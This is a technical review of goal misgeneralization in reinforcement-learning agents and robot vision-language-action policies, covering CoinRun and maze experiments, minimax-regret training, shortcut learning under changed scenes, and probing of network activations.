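In CoinRun, agents earned 10 points for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the designers' goal exactly. When the researchers moved the coin away from the end in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it far less often, and moving it in more levels helped further. Agents trained only with the coin at the end still missed it somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible coin, so it seems to have had some influence on them.

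The maze agents' habit of going to the corner was more persistent. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner, agents kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted the cheese's position perfectly.

Keys differ from the other cues because they are a means to the goal. Only opening a chest earns reward, but when chests are plentiful, gathering keys is most of the task. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right of the screen. The network seems to have learned to respond to the appearance of keys, and to have learned little about their use.

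Langosco and colleagues also compared the two parts of the CoinRun agent, the policy that chooses moves and the critic that predicts reward. On 950 images, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there and kept going right, although the critic's prediction had peaked just before the wall. A single reward had therefore produced two different wrong goals in one agent, "move right" in the policy and "reach the wall" in the critic. Both parts use the same image-processing layers, which must have encoded the wall for the critic to respond to it, but the policy did not stop there.

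### Colour, shape and the random seed

In the second maze, the agents chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 episodes, which excluded cases where the line blocked the way to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this was weaker evidence of a preference for colour over shape than it appeared, because the line was often missing from the agents' input. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this completely erased the line in about half and the gem in only about 20%.

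The researchers rebuilt the game with small mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours that stayed intact when the images were shrunk. This cut training from 40 hours to 40 minutes per agent, and they trained more than 1,000 agents. Within each group of 100, the agents differed only in the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Trained agents took 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 when moving at random. Because an agent heading for one object crosses the other by accident about 20% of the time, the researchers counted choosing an object in 80% of episodes as a full preference for it.

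After training on a yellow line, most of the agents again went for the yellow gem over a red line, though several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents went for the line while others still went for the gem, and most remained fully competent. This difference in goals came only from the agents' random seeds.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this result by how images store colour. A digital image has three grids of brightness values, for red, green and blue, and yellow is full brightness in both red and green. A network can find a yellow line in either grid, and nothing in training favours one over the other. For a network that relies on the red grid, the yellow gem stands out and the green line does not. Both objects are equally bright in the green grid, and the researchers think the agents that relied on it chose the line.

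Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this idea with plain black backgrounds. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. Their choices in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they favoured the yellow gem over a red line. The researchers had expected a stronger relationship. They also could not explain why agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one grid, split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

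Another 512 agents learned to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A different agent did worse than random moves when choosing between two lines that each appeared in a single grid. A laboratory that trains one robot gets one draw from a distribution like this, and may not be able to tell from ordinary test scores which draw it got.

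In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, which complicates the earlier findings about colour. The network, image size and colours all differed from those in the earlier experiments, so the results are hard to compare, and there is probably no general rule about which feature has more influence.

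The agents' choices were still orderly. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a single score, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

Most of these agents learned one goal and then another, which is closer to how modern robots are trained. Values from the first stage persisted through the second. Brown and Young model this by adding up the values of an object's features to get the object's value. Training raises the values of the current goal's features, faster for the more noticeable ones, until they add up to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 1 and shape gains value four times as fast as colour. Training on a red cross gives "cross" 0.8 and "red" 0.2. If the next goal is a blue cross, it starts at 0.8 and has only 0.2 left to gain, so "cross" rises to 0.96 and "blue" gets 0.04. A red cross then has a value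 of 1.16 and a blue cross 1.00, although the blue cross was the most recent goal.

The real agents showed the same pattern, with old values persisting and crowding out new ones. But each agent had only one random seed, and a version of the model that left out the order of training fitted the data nearly as well. Order seems to matter in particular cases but to explain little of the overall variation.

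### Average reward and worst-case regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analysed why training allows these failures and tested a different training objective. Let $V(\pi,\theta)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $G(\pi,\theta)$ be its regret, again the shortfall from the best possible policy in that level.

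Standard training maximises the average of $V$ over the training levels. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes. Ignoring the length of the route, a policy that always finds the cheese averages 1, and a policy that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so if it stops within 0.02 of the best average, it could end with either policy. In mazes where the cheese is never in the corner, the corner policy scores 0.

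The general theorem has the same form. If the share of training levels that separate the goal from the cue is no larger than the tolerance of training, then some policy counts as nearly optimal in training but still pursues the cue in deployment. The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but whether training finds it depends on whether the goal or the cue is easier to learn.

The alternative is to minimise regret under the worst possible mix of levels:

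$$\min_\pi\max_\Lambda\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\,G(\pi,\theta)$$

Here an adversary chooses the mix $\Lambda$ to maximize the policy's regret. Against the corner policy, it picks only mazes with the cheese outside the corner, and the regret is 1. The cheese-finding policy has a regret of 0 under any mix, so training that comes within 0.02 of the minimum cannot end with the corner policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy trained to within a given tolerance on this objective scores within the same tolerance of the best possible in deployment, for any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen.

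It matters that the adversary maximises regret instead of minimising reward, because an adversary that minimises reward can pick mazes where walls seal off the cheese, and no agent learns anything from those. When the researchers tried minimising reward, about 80% of the mazes the adversary selected were sealed in most settings, compared with 18% of ordinary corner mazes. A sealed maze has a regret of 0 because no policy could do better, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by picking it.

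The guarantee holds only if the designers can create the separating levels and the reward is correct in them. For the cup-clearing arm, that means a simulator or a real table where visitors sit on every side, with a contact penalty that works wherever they sit. The main proof also assumes that the policy observes everything relevant about the level. Partial observation is more realistic for a robot whose camera may not show a hand behind a box, but the version of the guarantee for that case has a weaker bound.

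### Where the practical methods fell short

The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds based on the earlier games. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in a corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Levels that separated the cue from the goal made up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 of the training levels. Agents trained with the standard method followed the cue until that share reached about 10% in the corner and key games, and 1% in the dish game. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every game.

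Practical adversaries approximate the theory by storing levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and training the agent on them again. A more advanced version also makes edited copies of these levels. In the corner game, agents trained with each of these methods learned the true goal when 1% of levels separated the goal from the cue, and some methods needed fewer such levels. The editing version, given exact regrets from an algorithm that solved each maze, was robust in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 separated the two.

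Exact regret isn't known for real household tasks, so a practical estimate is the agent's best score so far on a level minus its current average. This estimate failed badly in the key game because the agent rarely did well by luck in levels with few chests. Its best score there stayed low, so the estimate understated how much it could still gain. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than standard training.

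When training included no levels that separated the cue from the goal, the methods had none to amplify unless the edits could create some. Edits that moved the cheese freely solved this problem. Some agents still failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

In the dish game, the input marked the cheese once and the dish six times, which made the dish more prominent. In a side experiment that marked the dish only once, even standard training was fairly robust with few levels that separated the dish from the cheese. If camera images work the same way, a policy is more likely to rely on a chair that fills a quarter of the picture than on a hand that covers a few dozen pixels.

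In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tried a remedy for cases where designers cannot add levels that separate the cue from the goal to the main training. They paused a maze agent's training two-thirds of the way through and showed sample runs to the language model GPT-4 Turbo. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. They then recorded the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, asked GPT-4 to compare 1,800 pairs of runs, and fitted a reward model to its preferences. They used that model to supply the reward for the rest of the training, in the original mazes.

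The method improved the agent's test reward for seven of the ten sizes of cheese region and matched standard training for the other three. It did not help when the cheese was always in the same spot. GPT-4 was right 77% of the time about whether a path reached the cheese, though it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. Current models would presumably judge much better, but that would not help when the cheese is always in one spot, because going to the cheese and going to the corner are then the same behaviour and earn the same reward.

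### From game scores to a robot's encoder

When an agent runs past the coin, its encoder may have discarded information about the coin, or its policy may have ignored that information. The behaviour is the same either way. The CoinRun evidence on which happened is mixed. The coin made no clear difference to the critic's predictions, but maps of the pixels that affected those predictions occasionally highlighted it. Estimating recognition regret, as Hüyük and colleagues did, would help to distinguish the two explanations, but none of these experiments did this. Other researchers have directly examined the internals of CoinRun and maze agents.

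These games also differ greatly from robot control. The objects are a few pixels wide, the maze agents have four useful moves, and every network starts from random weights and learns only from reward. A pretrained vision model has probably been trained on many images of hands, so a robot built on one may not need reward to learn what a hand looks like. The robot could still learn to avoid the left side of the table instead of hands, because pretraining doesn't determine which features reward will reinforce.

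The argument about averages carries over to robots more easily because it does not depend on pixels or mazes. It applies wherever cases that separate the cue from the goal are rarer than the error rate that training tolerates. A robot arm that practises for a few hours at one table, with the same technician in the same chair, may never encounter such a case.

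## Robot policies tested in changed scenes

In a changed-scene test, researchers take a robot policy trained in one scene and alter the background, lighting, camera position, object colours or wording of the instruction. They keep the task the same and count how often the policy still succeeds.

Early tests used policies that learned to control simulated bodies from pixels and reward. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) built the *Distracting Control Suite*, which adds shifting colours, a moving camera and background video to standard tasks such as making a two-legged walker walk. The leading methods of the time did badly under these distractions, and worse as the distractions grew stronger. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, had already tried to train an encoder to ignore such distractions.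 They used a training target based on bisimulation, which gives similar representations to images that lead to similar rewards and similar futures. With unrelated video playing behind the simulated body, their encoder supported better control than one trained to reconstruct the image, because an encoder trained that way is rewarded for keeping the video.

Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) still fail after changes such as a new tablecloth, even though their pretraining on huge numbers of photographs should make them less sensitive to such changes. Most of the VLAs in these tests learned by imitation, so reward can't have caused the failures of those models.

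### Seven kinds of change

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Its extension, LIBERO-Plus, keeps the tasks but changes the conditions in seven ways, which *See What Matters* (2026) breaks down into 21 components. A full test has 10,030 episodes. The table shows success rates for three versions of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA from 2024, all trained by imitation. The figures for the first two come from *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), and those for the third from *AgenticRoboRL* (2026).

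| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version | OpenVLA-OFT+, trained on changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% | 92.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% | 30.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 85.8% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 93.9% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 74.2% | 77.6% |
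| All changes | 15.6% | 69.6% | 79.6% |

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* that OpenVLA succeeds 76.5% of the time in the original scenes. Moving the camera therefore removes almost all of its ability. In their comparison, which excludes images from the robot's wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds only 10.4% of the time after a camera change. The table's higher figure for OpenVLA-OFT is probably due to a wrist camera, whose view changes little when the outside camera moves.

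Newer models do much better. *PRTS* (2026) reports 80.7% overall for π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, after fine-tuning only on the original LIBERO scenes, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 87.8% with a policy fine-tuned on demonstrations. Pretraining seems to matter especially for camera changes. In *TBD-VLA* (2026), large-scale pretraining raised success under new camera positions by 58 percentage points. These averages don't show what the robots did when they failed, and several groups have built experiments to find out.

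### Why demonstrations teach shortcuts

Many VLAs learn from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded robot episodes from many laboratories. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) analysed 27 of its sub-datasets and found that each contains little visual variety and that they hardly overlap. A policy can therefore use the look of a scene to predict which laboratory recorded it, and so which tasks are likely. When the researchers told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

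They measure the problem with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the camera position carries no information about the task and 1 when it identifies the task completely. For two sub-datasets of equal weight that share no tasks and no camera positions, it equals

$$\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of tasks and camera positions within both sub-datasets, in bits. If each laboratory films one task from one position, $C$ is 0 and the measure is 1. If each films four equally common tasks from four equally common positions, mixing them freely, each source of variety contributes 2 bits, $C$ is 8, and the measure drops to a third. The camera position still shows which laboratory made the recording, but it no longer determines the task. Sharing tasks or positions between the laboratories can lower the measure further.

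Xing and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm in LIBERO. They paired one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions and a second range with another set, trained policies by imitation, and then tested them with the pairings swapped. Widening the range of viewpoints within each set, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced reliance on shortcuts in all three policies they tried, including π0, the predecessor of π0.5. But increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own viewpoint reduced the success of MiniVLA, a small VLA, to zero on the swapped pairings, because each viewpoint now appeared with only one task.

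The real-robot version used an AgileX PIPER arm and two cameras, each paired with a different object and instruction. After fine-tuning by imitation, π0 succeeded in 20% of trials when the objects and instructions were switched between cameras. Its shortcut score, which measures whether it did the other task instead of the instructed one, was 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras, raised success to 75% and lowered the shortcut score to zero. When new recordings were not possible, the researchers used an image generator to show each demonstration from the other camera's position, which raised success to 55% and lowered the shortcut score to 0.15.

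In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated videos of demonstrations with new backgrounds and lighting, and found that using too many of them can make training unstable. Their method uses a statistic of the image features to choose the mix of real and generated data before any policy is trained. It improved the success of imitation-trained policies in changed scenes by over 54% on a real two-armed robot that picked up a toy and folded clothes.

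### Training a policy to predict the task without the view

Kim and colleagues changed what the policy learns to represent. They first trained two video encoders, one to capture the task and one to capture appearance. The task encoder learned to give the same clip similar representations under different viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting. The appearance encoder learned to give different clips similar representations when they shared those visual conditions. A penalty discouraged overlap between the two encoders' representations. The researchers then trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) by imitation and made it predict the task encoder's representation of the next moments. The VLA chooses its actions from that prediction and a representation of the present moment, which training discourages from including appearance.

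To test for shortcuts, the researchers filmed five LIBERO tasks only from the left and five others only from the right, then swapped the views. The last column shows how often the arm did a task from the group originally filmed from that view, instead of the task it was given.

| Training, all by imitation | Success, familiar views | Success, swapped views | Followed the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VLA | 68% | 0% | 73% |
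| With more varied images in pretraining | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| Also predicting ordinary video features | 76% | 0% | 65% |
| Full method | 66% | 58% | 5% |

Pretraining on more varied images made the policy better at the tasks but hardly less dependent on the viewpoint. Predicting the future didn't reduce this dependence either, as long as the predicted features still contained the viewpoint.

On the four visual changes in LIBERO-Plus, the method averages 69.1% success, against 57.7% for OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera. But its success falls to 2.9% when the instruction is reworded, where OpenVLA-OFT scores 70.5%. Across all seven kinds of change, it scores 50.8%, behind OpenVLA-OFT's 55.8%. A user who phrased a request in an unfamiliar way would find this robot nearly useless.

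Kim and colleagues used a real UR5e arm and gave 50 demonstrations each of two tasks, pointing to a cup and placing a die. Instructions about red targets always came with the left camera view, and those about blue targets with the right. When they swapped the views, the plain imitation policy followed the command in 29.7% of trials and went for the wrong colour in 47.2%. The full method followed the command in 80.2% and never went for the wrong colour. They tested ordinary visual changes on three other tasks: standing a shoe upright, pulling a tissue from a box and closing a laptop. Changes in viewpoint, background, lighting and sensor noise cut the plain policy's success rate from 84.1% to 48.3%, and the full method's from 88.9% to 83.8%. The full method's success rate was 82.0% with shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter, which its encoders had not trained on.

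### When a cue outweighs the instruction

The same demonstrations can produce shortcuts in one VLA and none in another. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several VLAs by imitation on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, then tested each task from the other's viewpoint. In 99 to 100% of trials, π0, π0.5 and MiniVLA did the task paired with that viewpoint in training rather than the one requested. SmolVLA, a much smaller model than π0 or π0.5, never did. Replacing its vision-language backbone generally made it worse, and even the backbone with the best scores on general benchmarks gave low success and many shortcuts.

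Their remedy, task scrubbing, attaches a small classifier to the visual part of the network during training. The classifier is trained to predict the task from the image alone, while the visual part is adjusted to make those predictions fail. This keeps shifting the visual signs of the task, so the network can rely on the instruction more easily than on those signs.

The researchers also tried this in RoboTwin, a simulator with a two-armed ALOHA robot. The robot had to place a cube on a blue mat to its left or a red mat to its right, and in training the colour of the background matched the side. A physical ALOHA robot had to place a cup on the left or right. In training, the purple cup always went left with a blue towel in the background, and the green cup always went right without the towel. The table shows results with the pairings crossed, before and after scrubbing. All the policies learned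 by imitation.

| Setting | Policy | Success | Followed the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% |
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% |
| LIBERO | SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% |
| RoboTwin | π0 | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% |
| RoboTwin | SmolVLA | 5% → 86% | 0% → 0% |
| Physical ALOHA | SmolVLA | 47.5% → 92.5% | 27.5% → 0% |
| Physical ALOHA | SmolVLA with an older backbone | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% |

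The physical-robot results come from one trained network per condition and 20 trials per pairing, and each experiment used only two tasks. For π0.5 in LIBERO, the policy from one of the three training runs still followed the cue about 90% of the time, and average success on the original pairings fell from 66% to 45%. The method also needs a task label for every demonstration.

Scrubbing doesn't remove the cue from the representation. Classifiers trained afterwards could still identify the task from the visual features, so the representation remains over-specific even though the policy no longer acts on the irrelevant part. Other work tries to protect the encoder itself. For example, *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) ties OpenVLA's encoder to a pretrained one during imitation.

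### Familiar movements in rearranged scenes

A changed scene sometimes requires a different movement, even with the same instruction. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, distinguish these changes from ones that don't affect the correct movement. They tested the official π0.5 policy for LIBERO, which was trained by imitation, on four groups of tasks from a variant called LIBERO-PRO. The policy succeeded 91 to 99% of the time with reworded instructions, depending on the group, but only 9 to 47% of the time when two objects swapped places.

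In 381 trials designed to make the policy fail, it carried out a movement it had learned for a different situation in 69% of cases and lost coherence in only 4%. It was still using its camera. In nine trials, the researchers swapped the objects and moved them by 10 cm, and each time the arm adjusted its reach to the new position but went for whichever object now stood near the usual spot. The policy had evidently represented where that object was but had not combined the instruction with the scene to pick the right one.

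Tests that only reword the instruction can't reveal this fault, because a policy can pass them by repeating the familiar movement. A high success rate on them is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

Adding demonstrations helped only when they were more varied. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5, an imitation-learning policy, on 400 demonstrations of putting objects in a box with a real UR5e arm. When all the demonstrations used one layout, the policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with the objects in new positions. When the same number were spread over four mirrored layouts, and training paired demonstrations of the same instruction from different layouts, it succeeded in 35 of 40.

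### Reinforcement learning and imitation on the same model

None of these results shows whether reward would have done better than imitation. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two directly on OpenVLA. A simulated WidowX arm had to pick up an object and put it on a plate, with 16 table surfaces and 16 objects in training. The imitation version learned from 16,000 demonstrations generated by a motion-planning program, beyond which more demonstrations did not help. The other version started from 140 demonstrations and then trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it on the plate.

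The researchers tested three groups of changes. The visual tests used new tables and strange textures laid over the objects or the whole image. The semantic tests used new objects, new receptacles, new wording and scenes with more than one candidate. The execution tests changed the starting positions or moved the object partway through. The table averages the success rates within each group and gives the drop as a share of each policy's success rate in training conditions.

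| Condition | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Drop, imitation | Drop, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78% | 94% | | |
| Visual changes | 64% | 77% | 18% | 18% |
| Semantic changes | 54% | 73% | 31% | 22% |
| Execution changes | 40% | 78% | 49% | 17% |

The policy trained by reinforcement learning succeeded more often than the imitation policy throughout, but visual changes reduced both success rates by the same proportion. Liu and colleagues suspect that neither kind of training makes a policy robust to visual changes beyond what it gains from the variety of tables in training. With the strongest textures over the objects, the reinforcement learning policy grasped the right object slightly less often than the imitation policy (80% against 84%), though it finished the task more often.

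The reward-trained policy had a moderate advantage under semantic changes. New wording reduced the imitation policy's success by 14% and the reward-trained policy's by 5%. The difference with unfamiliar objects may be more about grasping than meaning, since the imitation policy sometimes kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding.

The imitation policy and the reward-trained policy differed most in the execution tests. When the object jumped to a new place partway through, the imitation policy succeeded 29% of the time and the reward-trained policy 75%. The reward-trained policy's training had included failed grasps and recoveries, which the planner's smooth demonstrations presumably lacked. Human demonstrations might have contained more corrections, so the experiment may overstate the weakness of imitation in general. It also covered only one task, in simulation.

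In *π_RL*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted PPO to π0 and π0.5, whose way of generating actions had made ordinary reinforcement learning difficult. They reported gains in both familiar and changed conditions. *π-StepNFT* (2026) lists the results of one version of this method on a similar pick-and-place task. In familiar conditions, it raised the success rate of π0.5 from 40.1% after imitation to 90.9%. With new starting positions, the rate rose from 31.2% to 54.5%. The new positions therefore caused a relative drop of 22% for the imitation policy and 40% for the reward-trained policy, the opposite of the pattern in OpenVLA. For π0, the relative drop was 56% after imitation and 42% after reward training. A robot's owner would still prefer the reward-trained π0.5 for its higher success rate, but these results don't show that reward made it less dependent on the positions it had practised.

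Chen, Hou and colleagues trained their imitation-trained π0.5 further with PPO in the original scenes. Success in training rose from about 80% to 88%, but in the tests with swapped objects or a new goal, every result stayed within 4 points of its value before PPO. This fits the earlier argument about planted cues, because the familiar movement already earned the full reward in the original scenes. The researchers ran only 40 rounds of PPO with one random seed, so longer training might do more.

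*AgenticRoboRL* improves visual robustness in another way, by applying reinforcement learning to a planner that directs a frozen VLA. Gains on LIBERO-Plus ranged from 2.2 points for new object layouts to 7.0 points for new lighting. Because the VLA is frozen, the improvement must come from better decisions about how to use it.

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, supply the information that the reward lacks. For each camera image $o$ in training they make two altered versions. In $o_{\text{same}}$ they remove stray objects and replace the background, and in $o_{\text{moved}}$ they shift or turn the target object. They then add two terms to the PPO objective, which training minimises:

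$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{PPO}}+\alpha\,D(o,o_{\text{same}})-\beta\,\min\{c,\,D(o,o_{\text{moved}})\}$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart the policy's action probabilities are for the two images, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each term, and $c$ caps the last term so that it can't dominate. Training penalizes the policy for acting differently when only the background has changed and rewards it for acting differently when the target has moved. Peng and colleagues compare actions because a representation that ignores the background doesn't guarantee that the policy's actions will ignore it too. In simulated tests with new objects, textures, viewpoints, lighting and target positions, the method beat ordinary PPO by 16.6 points on π0.5 and 9.1 on OpenVLA.

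Reinforcement learning thus seems to help a VLA most with carrying out movements and recovering from errors, somewhat less with unfamiliar objects and wording, and least with telling relevant from irrelevant parts of an image. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) summarizes earlier studies similarly. The evidence for this ranking comes almost entirely from simulated pick-and-place tasks.

### What a drop in success shows about people's interests

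If a robot fails when only the background has changed, it has fallen short of its designers' intent, because the intended behaviour would still have worked. Such tests compare behaviour with designer intent fairly directly, but the success rate alone doesn't show why the robot failed. In the crossed LIBERO trials, SmolVLA succeeded 10% of the time and never followed the cue, while MiniVLA almost never succeeded and always followed it. Xing, Kim and Gerigk and their colleagues count what the robot does when it fails, which distinguishes wrong goals from lost skill. Distinguishing a poor encoder from a poor policy would require regret estimates like those of Hüyük and colleagues.

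The tests contain much less information about bystanders. None of the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus adds a person to the scene. Success depends on where objects end up, such as the cube in the instructed region or the can in the box, so a robot could knock a visitor's hand aside while moving the can and still pass.

A hand near the cups is also hard to classify as either a change the robot should ignore or one it should act on, which is how scene changes are usually divided. The instruction and the target stay the same, as they do with a new tablecloth, but the arm should move differently. Peng and colleagues make their altered images by keeping the pixels of the robot, the target object and the receptacle and replacing everything else. This procedure would normally erase a hand on the table, and the training objective would then penalise the policy for acting differently when the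 hand was there. Their simulated scenes contain no people, so the method did no such harm in the experiment. If a team applied it unchanged to recordings from a home, their robot could become more reliable with cups but less responsive to hands, and a higher score on a changed-scene test would not show that it responded less to hands.

The reward-trained arm in the experiment by Liu and colleagues can probably react to changes in a scene, since it coped well when its target jumped to a new place. However, its reward depended on that target. To learn whether an arm reacts as well to a person entering the scene, testers would have to put a hand or a dummy there, move it during the task, and count contact as failure.

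## Measurements inside the network before and after reinforcement learning

When a robot arm strikes a person's hand, researchers can't tell from its behaviour whether the network failed to represent the hand or represented it and moved anyway. They can look for evidence in the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the network turns an image into a movement. The representation is the set of activations at the encoder's output. Comparing activations from before and after reinforcement learning also helps show what reward training changed.

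### Probes, similarity analysis and interventions

A probe tests whether a small classifier can predict a fact about an image from the network's activations. To test whether the cup-clearing arm's network encodes the presence of a hand, an engineer could run 1,000 images through the frozen network, half of them with a hand on the table, then train a classifier on the activations from 800 images and test it on the other 200. If the accuracy is near 100%, the activations contain the information. Accuracy near 50% is no better than guessing, but the information might still be there in a form this classifier can't detect.

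The main weakness of probes is that the policy may not use the information they find. For example, a probe might detect the "don't" in "don't touch her hand" even if the robot goes on to touch it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave several VLAs different kinds of instruction, including negated ones. Probes on the late layers identified the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet when told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 96.7% of 30 trials.

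Representational similarity analysis measures how alike a layer's activations are for each pair of scenes, without using a classifier. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 4 when the cup is on the left and −4 when it is on the right, and the second is 1 when a hand is present and −1 when it is not. A common measure, cosine similarity, runs from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for patterns that point the same way. It is 0.88 for two scenes that differ only in the hand's presence and −0.88 for two that differ only in the cup's side. The second activation shows exactly whether a hand is present, and a policy could act on it, but an analyst might conclude from the similarities that the layer carries little information about the hand.

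Interventions test directly whether activations affect behaviour. An engineer could record the activations while a hand is on the table, then paste them into a run where the table is clear. If the arm swerves around empty space, those activations influence its movements. However, pasting a whole layer transfers everything in it, so the result doesn't show which information mattered. Edits can also create combinations of activations that never occur naturally. Deleting a single feature may have no effect even when the network uses that information, because it may also be stored elsewhere. When Grant and colleagues deleted features one at a time, between 28% and 92% of the concept-task combinations they tested showed no effect.

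### Agents trained from scratch

The CoinRun and maze agents that ran past coins and cheese were early subjects for measurements inside the network. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues found features in a CoinRun agent that responded to recognisable objects such as coins and enemies. When they edited the network's weights to blind the agent to particular hazards, it failed at those hazards more often. Agents trained on fewer levels had features that were harder to interpret, and they proposed that interpretable features arise only when training is varied enough. If they are right, an encoder trained at one table with one technician may respond to hands without having any feature that an engineer could recognise as "hand".

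In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Turner and colleagues studied an agent trained in mazes with cheese near the upper right corner. They identified 11 channels (grids of activations laid out like the maze) that tracked the cheese's location. They could partly steer the agent towards squares they chose by editing these channels. The agent often went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, so at least some of its failures happened while the network still represented the cheese's location.

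More recently, Halvagal and colleagues asked whether the choice of algorithm affects which situations a network groups together. They trained two networks on a maze copied from a mouse study, where reaching the goal takes six left-or-right choices. One network learned with DQN, which predicts each action's future reward and picks the best action. The other learned with PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and uses a critic only as an aid. Both networks had the same layers except for their outputs, received the same pictures and solved the maze.

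Similarity analysis showed that DQN and PPO grouped places in the maze differently. DQN gave similar activations to places with the same role, such as mirror-image junctions, even when their best moves differed. PPO gave similar activations to places with the same best move, regardless of location. Only 5% of the pairs of places that share a best move also share a role, so PPO's grouping by move can't be a by-product of grouping by role.

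DQN also learns from a store of past experience, while PPO learns only from what the current policy does. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the learning objective, the researchers trained a third network with Deep SARSA, which predicts value as DQN does but learns from current behaviour as PPO does. In a smaller version of the labyrinth, this network grouped places the way DQN had. The objective therefore seems to affect how a network groups places more than the source of the data does.

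This difference could matter to the visitor at the table. Suppose the reward subtracts 5 points for striking a hand and 1 for knocking a jug, and the same detour avoids both. A network organised by best moves has little need to distinguish the hand from the jug, but one that predicts the reward of every action must do so, because pushing straight ahead loses more points when the obstacle is a hand. If someone later moves the robot to a cramped table where it must brush against something, only the value-predicting network would already distinguish the two.

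Halvagal and colleagues found some evidence that the grouping affects later learning. They trained agents on one Atari game and then another. Earlier training generally helped DQN, but it mostly had no effect on PPO or made it worse. DQN did badly after moving from Space Invaders, which has left-right symmetry, to Pong, which has top-bottom symmetry. These results come from three runs per condition and don't prove that the grouping caused the difference. The similarity patterns were also weaker in Pong than in the labyrinth.

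PPO also has a critic that predicts value, and in these experiments the critic shared an encoder with the policy. The policy's corrections evidently affected the encoder more than the critic's did. Yarats and colleagues blocked the policy's corrections from reaching their encoder, so that encoder might be organised more like DQN's, though nobody seems to have checked.

### An image-language model before and after reward

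Most current robots start from a pretrained model, so a more relevant question is how reward changes a network that can already interpret images. Zhang and colleagues studied image-language models that played card games and navigated rooms. They saved 11 copies of one model during 150 steps of reinforcement learning and probed each copy at the encoder's output and at two of the language layers that receive it.

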